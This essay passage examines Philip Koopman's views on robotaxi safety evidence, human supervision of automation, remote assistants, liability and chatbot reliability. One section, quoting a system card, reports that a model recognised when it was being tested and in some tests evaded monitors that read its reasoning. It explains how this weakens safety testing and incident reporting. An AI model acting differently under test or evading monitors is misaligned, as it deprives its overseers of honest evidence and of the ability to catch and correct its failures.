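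Even if Waymo had driven its 220 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would exclude only fatal-crash rates above about 1.4 per 100 million miles, which is higher than Koopman's figure for human drivers. Yoshida and Koopman are therefore right that there is not enough mileage to prove that robotaxis save lives. City Journal accepts that proof will take time but treats the drop in milder crashes as good evidence in the meantime. Koopman's 2023 slides offer a counterargument, which is that people are good at avoiding the worst crashes, so a computer might have fewer crashes but a larger share of deadly ones. But with serious crashes down by 94%, each remaining one would have to be about 17 times as likely to kill for deaths to stay level, which is possible but would be surprising. Koopman told Embedded in 2025 that there was "no technical basis" for knowing that robotaxis would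 ever save lives, which now looks too strong for Waymo in the cities where it has driven.

Koopman has not changed his view of what the numbers can establish. In an online exchange with a reader, he called Waymo's claims overstated and correctly noted that, even if true, they do not apply to other companies.

### "Trust us, bro"

Koopman calls the industry's approach to the public "Trust us, bro". In his parody for Embedded, companies promise to save lives in ten years, so "never mind the person we killed last Tuesday". He objects that nobody can disprove the promise for a decade, and that future benefits do not entitle a company to endanger people now. His 2023 slides recommended a "do no harm" deployment strategy.

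Slotkin (2026) takes the opposing view that caution also leads to deaths. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* argues that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year and that people's inflated opinion of their own driving is slowing adoption. If Waymo's results hold up as it expands, the argument has merit, because the safety benefit is already available and any delay would lead to avoidable deaths.

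But much of what Koopman complains about has little to do with that trade-off. Robotaxis have blocked fire trucks, driven past stopped school buses and honked at each other in a car park at four in the morning. He argues that safety drivers or remote monitors could prevent many basic driving errors, and that the technology can advance without people having to put up with those errors. A company can fix such problems while keeping its cars on the road, and should do so even if its average safety record is good. "Trust us" also describes some companies better than others. Waymo has published enough data for outsiders to check its crash rate, but they have to take a company's word for its crash rate if it keeps its mileage secret.

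Koopman told Congress in July 2023 that it would "easily be 5 years (or perhaps 25 years)" before the technology matured, meaning vehicles that are safe and reliable at scale. He thought another technological breakthrough might be necessary. Less than three years later, the leading company was providing over 400,000 trips a week, according to Smith and Wansley's *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026). Koopman also told the hearing that no independently vetted data showed a safety benefit from automated driving. That was fair at the time, but the IIHS study has since made it out of date.

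The forecast has not failed. Its earliest date is July 2028, and a fleet that needs remote staff and repeated recalls is arguably not mature. But a range of 5 to 25 years is hard to get wrong, especially when "mature" has no agreed test. The forecast was more useful as a warning to legislators in 2023 not to write laws for a technology that did not yet exist than as a prediction.

Koopman also distrusts impressive demonstrations by chatbots. Alan Turing proposed that if someone exchanging typed messages cannot tell a computer from a person, the computer might as well be a person. Koopman calls this a poor test of intelligence but "a really good test of gullibility". He cites ELIZA, an early program that some people took for a human even though it mostly repeated users' own words with small changes. A smooth robotaxi ride can mislead in a similar way, because a few uneventful miles provide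 no evidence about failures that occur once in 100 million miles.

### Do chatbots have any regard for truth?

In the same November 2025 interview, Koopman said that everything a chatbot generates is "BS" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether a statement is true. Koopman compared chatbots to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the blanks in a story with random words. On his account, a chatbot's text is statistically consistent with how people use language, but the reader has to judge whether it is true. In his view, the term "hallucination" instead implies that the machine could have known.

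If truth played no part in what chatbots produce, they should be unable to detect when they are about to be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this ability. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*). In October it had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*).

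These figures partly support Koopman, because guessing instead of admitting ignorance is much closer to bluffing than to seeing things that aren't there, which makes "hallucination" an odd name for it. But he speaks of chatbots as if they were all alike, although the rates differ almost fifteenfold. A low rate alone doesn't show that a model can detect when it lacks an answer, since a model that declined every question would score zero. But a model that answers many questions correctly and declines most of the others must have some internal signal of which questions it can answer.

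Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof that only sounds right is worthless. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Filling in plausible words, as in Mad Libs, could not produce such a proof. The result also counts against Koopman's view that chatbots struggle with novelty.

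He could reply that the regard for truth came from Lean and from Alpöge, who guided the work. That reply has some merit. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. But a checker can only reject bad steps, so something else has to propose good ones far more often than chance would.

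"No regard for truth" is wrong as a description of the best models in late 2026, but it is still useful as advice to users. The proof checker Lean is the kind of safeguard Koopman wants because, unlike a human checker, it doesn't become careless through boredom. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check. A parent who asks about a dose of medicine gets an equally fluent answer whether the model knows or is guessing.

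### When the system can tell that it is a test

The hazard on OpenAI's list that has no counterpart in cars appears in the company's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's safety tests published in November 2026. According to the card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

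Signs that a model recognises tests undermine the rule of three, which works only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. They do not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. A robotaxi company can get closer to a fair sample by driving on more kinds of streets, but the developers of a model that can tell tests from real use would have to rely more on what they observe after release. A model that evades its monitors weakens this field feedback, because some of the incidents that should correct the safety case never reach the hazard log.

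## Human supervision, accountability and the place of ethics

When testing cannot show a system is safe, companies often assign a person to watch it and catch its mistakes. Koopman has little faith in this safeguard and objects even more to what happens to the person when it fails.

### Why people supervise automation badly

Koopman told Embedded that engineers had known since before he was born that people are terrible at supervising automation. A driver will pay attention if the car makes a life-threatening mistake every mile. But after a thousand correct stops at red lights, the driver will react too late when the car misses one. He expects the same of someone who checks medical images after a thousand accurate results. In his view, telling people to concentrate or shaming them when they fail does not help, because they would have to be superhuman to succeed.

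Better automation can therefore add surprisingly little safety. Suppose a system makes a mistake once in 100 tries and an alert supervisor catches nine mistakes out of ten, so one gets through in every 1,000 tries. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. If the supervisor, now with little to do, catches only one mistake in ten, 0.9 mistakes per 1,000 tries still get through.

Supervisors also need time to understand the situation. Koopman accepts that the often-quoted figure of ten seconds may be enough to take over on an empty highway. If the car requests help because something is going badly wrong ahead, he would allow 45 seconds or a minute. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than a third of a mile in 45 seconds. He suspects that a person who intervenes only occasionally can help reliably only after the car has stabilized itself.

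Koopman worries less about trained professionals such as airline pilots and physicians, provided they have backups and work within a thoughtfully designed system. The dose example shows why those conditions matter, since the nurse is a trained professional but still gets bored, and nobody checks the answers afterwards. He gave no figures for how much better professionals do.

People who check a chatbot's writing face anchoring as well as boredom. Koopman said that several times a chatbot's first draft had set him on "the wrong path on the wrong mountain", and that refining it would not have helped. Someone who corrects a draft sentence by sentence can easily miss that the whole approach is wrong. Elecia White had a better experience when she asked Google's Gemini about control theory. She could recognise correct answers because she started with material she knew and moved one step at a time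 into mathematics she didn't. A parent asking about a dose of medicine usually lacks the knowledge to check the answer this way.

### The moral crumple zone

Some companies rely on a human supervisor even though all this is well known. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the supervisor's position. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, the person nearest the automation takes the blame, which protects the manufacturer. Koopman describes that person as disposable, able to absorb blame once.

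In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a roundtable discussion, Koopman said the deeper cause was Uber's poor safety culture and its lack of any real system for managing safety.

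Another participant, the computer engineer Marilyn Wolf, cited simulations described in the federal accident report. In the simulations, the driver-assistance system built into the car, a Volvo, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 scenarios and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. But that system was off whenever Uber's was running, so Uber was relying on a human driver, who could get bored, instead of an automatic safeguard.

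The driver still bears some blame. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman separates mistakes that people should not have made, such as turning up for a shift drunk, from those that poor procedures or an unsafe design make inevitable. Looking at a phone in a test car is at least partly the first kind. But a company whose plan depends on hours of unbroken attention should expect some drivers to look away.

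### How a driver becomes a "remote assistant"

A robotaxi has no driver on board to blame, but it does have remote staff. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman argues that the industry is trying to ensure that nobody has to answer for the remote staff's mistakes. He imagines a trolley that follows a line on the road, so the only driving left is stopping and going at traffic lights.

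At first the driver sits on board with an accelerator and a brake. If the driver mistakes a red light for green, sets off and hits someone, the driver is responsible, and the victim can also sue the trolley company. Koopman then changes the arrangement bit by bit:

- The driver moves to a remote office and works from a video feed.
- Two buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals.
- Software handles most lights, and the driver watches and corrects it.
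- When the software is unsure, it stops the trolley and displays the question "Is this light green or red?"
- The software becomes so reliable that drivers work in a call centre and connect only when a trolley asks that question.
- After a crash, investigators find that the buttons feed into a machine-learning model, which has learned to go when the driver presses "go".

In the last step, the company renames its drivers "remote assistants" without changing the engineering, and announces that they give advice but do not directly control the trolley. An assistant who presses "go" at a red light is now supposedly not responsible for a resulting crash, because the computer was driving.

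Koopman thinks Waymo has more or less reached this point. He cites its letter of 17 February 2026 to Senator Markey, in which Waymo states that the automated system is "responsible for all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". Yet in the red-light incident of January 2024, the car acted on a remote worker's wrong answer. A moped rider, apparently reacting to the car, lost control and fell, though nobody reported an injury.

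*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a similar incident in Austin in January 2026. A robotaxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus, as three human drivers had done. The computer did not reject the bad advice in either case, although defenders of remote assistance say that it does.

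The person at the end of Koopman's series of small steps sees and controls less than the driver who started on board, even though he is right that no step before the renaming obviously turns the driver into something else. His account of human roles handles this difference better. It replaces "driver" and "assistant" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. A supervisor has to notice trouble unprompted, while a decider answers when the machine asks. The decider's duty covers only that one decision, but Koopman insists that it is a real duty, since asking would be pointless if the answer made no difference. The decider role also avoids the problem of the thousand red lights, as long as the machine can tell when it needs help.

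Koopman expects most embodied AI to need people in most of these roles, so the same evasion could appear elsewhere. In his 2026 slides, he imagines a surgeon working with a partly automated robot. A remote operator gives the robot a dangerous input, and afterwards someone blames the AI in the robot arm.

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) had already described this kind of wrong in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They use "agency laundering" for cases in which people insert technology into a decision and so obscure who is morally responsible for the result. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) fears that granting AI agents even limited legal personhood would make this excuse official. Koopman says an Oklahoma law already makes the computer itself responsible for a crash or traffic violation, which he finds laughable because a computer is not a legal person.

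### The care of a competent human

Koopman wants courts to hold AI to the standard of a competent and careful human when it takes over a responsibility that a human would normally have. If the AI falls short, he thinks the manufacturer should be liable for negligence, because a computer has no money and jail would not deter it.

He illustrated the standard to Embedded with robotaxis that stopped in firehouse driveways and blocked fire trucks. By his account, the companies said their cars stop when something goes wrong because the companies care about safety. Koopman asked what a careful driver would have done. If the engine had fallen out, the driver could have done nothing, and he would not expect more of a robotaxi. But if the car could still move at one mile per hour, almost any driver would have moved it the 20 feet needed to clear the driveway, particularly with a police officer shouting.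 By this standard, a robotaxi that could have moved but didn't has failed, even if its average record is good.

This comparison requires neither crash statistics nor access to the software. Under product liability, by contrast, victims have to show that the product was defective. Someone whose house burned down while a robotaxi blocked the fire truck would have to pay experts to find out why the car stopped, and if the behaviour was learned, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Koopman, an engineer, told Embedded that such a lawsuit rarely pays unless the loss exceeds roughly $1 million or $10 million, and that few lawyers would take a case over a single mishap.

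Remote assistants add to the difficulty. Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, describes how a victim could end up with nobody to sue if the company says the assistant has no safety role and the victim's lawyers find no flaw in the car's design. Koopman would have the manufacturer and the operating company settle between themselves who pays. He would also hold assistants and their employers accountable, but only to the extent that they could have avoided the harm.

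Strict liability is another alternative to an ordinary product-defect claim, besides negligence. Under it, a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was not negligent. Brookings' *When medical robots fail* recommends it for machines that replace a physician entirely. Patients would then not have to argue about what a careful doctor would have done, but companies would have to pay for some harm that no amount of care could have prevented. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, stays closer to Koopman by comparing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, with people. Ramakrishnan wants the duty of care to cover economic or emotional injury that such a model causes by acting much like a serious human wrongdoer.

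### Whether computers are harder to hold to account

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that people can hold computers accountable. Those who disagree, he says, really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer, and he considers punishment only a clumsy way to get better behaviour. A company can record everything its cars do, take them off the road and reprogram them, which for a human driver would be like compulsory neurosurgery. Masley estimates that human drivers run over animals 75 to 150 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars do, and many of those drivers leave before anyone can identify them.

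He is right that companies have more ways to correct a computer than anyone has to correct a person, but the corrections do not always work. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* cites Waymo's prompt incident reports and software recalls as proof that the system works. Yet after Waymo patched its software in December 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses, violations continued through January and another occurred in March. The article contrasts Waymo with Tesla, whose manual makes the owner responsible for the car's speed and control even when its supervised self-driving feature is on.

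A company also needs a reason to make corrections. Bad publicity gives Waymo one, as Masley notes, but it may have little effect on a little-known maker of warehouse robots. A software update also does not pay the hospital bills of someone the car has already hit. Koopman is concerned with those bills and the pressure they put on manufacturers. Koopman and Masley mostly mean different things by accountability, though Masley agrees that companies should not use computers to avoid it.

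A harder problem for Koopman is that his careful-human test can be too lenient. In the 2021 roundtable, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, pointed out that a radar under a car could detect a deer behind parked vehicles, where no driver could see it. If the car ignores the signal and hits the deer, the test excuses it. At the time, Koopman wanted autonomous vehicles to be 10 to 100 times as safe as human drivers, partly because the public would see the one person a robotaxi killed but not those it statistically saved. That figure applies to a whole fleet and the careful-human test to a single incident, so he can consistently want both, but the test works best as a minimum.

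For some tasks, there is no careful human to compare the AI with. No person could hold millions of conversations at once, as a chatbot does, or read them all to check the answers. Koopman's rule applies to responsibilities that a human would normally have, so it does not cover these tasks. A court could instead ask what a careful developer would have tested, monitored or held back. But then the victim would again need experts to find out what happened inside the company, an expense Koopman wants to spare people.

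### Ethics as part of acceptable safety

The best-known ethical puzzle about self-driving cars is the trolley problem, which is unrelated to Koopman's imaginary trolley. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Moral Machine, an online poll from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put similar choices to millions of people, such as whether a car should hit a grandmother to save a child.

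In the roundtable, Koopman called the trolley problem a distraction from more pressing matters, such as who decides when a vehicle is ready for public roads. He said that no car can assess a scene or predict injuries well enough to make the choices the problem poses. He added that if cars recognised hospital staff by their scrubs and gave them priority, other pedestrians would start wearing scrubs. Kuipers said that a good driver avoids the dilemma by slowing down on a narrow street before anything happens, and Koopman agreed.

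The ethical problems that Koopman and colleagues took more seriously are hard to separate from safety. A vision system may fail to detect someone because of something like skin colour, a wheelchair or a yellow raincoat, which is both unfair to that person and a hazard. Koopman and Widen also treat an unequal distribution of risk as grounds for a safety constraint. Koopman also warned that a company can manage its financial risk well and still sell an unsafe product, if settling a few lawsuits costs less than a better design. His example was the fuel-tank fires in the Ford Pinto.

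Traffic law raises ethical questions too. Widen proposed that an autonomous vehicle should obey every traffic law unless it has to break one to avoid an accident and can do so without endangering anyone. Koopman replied that human drivers use far more discretion, such as when they put two wheels over the centre line to give more room to someone changing a tyre. Society tolerates this partly because the driver is accountable if it goes wrong.

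Koopman took the same approach in *A practical list of embodied AI safety concerns*, his five-part newsletter series from May and June 2025. The first two parts are about using AI to evade accountability and transparency. The next two cover harmful synthetic content and the pollution of public information, whether by accident or on purpose. The last covers "other ethical issues", which suggests that he also regards the first four as ethical issues, although he calls them all safety concerns in the title. The third and fourth are an odd fit for embodied AI, since a chatbot can spread misinformation without controlling anything physical.

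Many researchers keep AI ethics and AI safety further apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe a struggle between the two fields over attention and funding. They compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of AI labs and individual researchers. The ethics papers deal most often with discrimination and other present injustices, while the safety papers concentrate on technical failures and the risks posed by AI systems' capabilities.

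AI ethics and AI safety still share several problems, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and systems that are used on data unlike their training data. On governance, ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable, while safety researchers more often want systems to be technically reliable, and Koopman wants both. The people in yellow show how close the two fields can be, because a safety researcher would see a model failing on unfamiliar data and an ethics researcher would see a group of people being harmed.

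Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers have grown more alike over the years, with the safety papers becoming more like the ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent similarity by making papers sound the same. Their safety collection leaves out papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, which would probably have excluded much of Koopman's work on cars.

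Koopman does not appear to have commented directly on the quarrel between the two fields, but these texts suggest that he would see little reason to choose a side, since he thinks discrimination, evasion of blame and software failure can each make a product unacceptable. His method suits ethical problems that lead to an identifiable loss. It helps less with disputes such as whether a company may train a model on people's data without their consent, where the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has suffered a loss.
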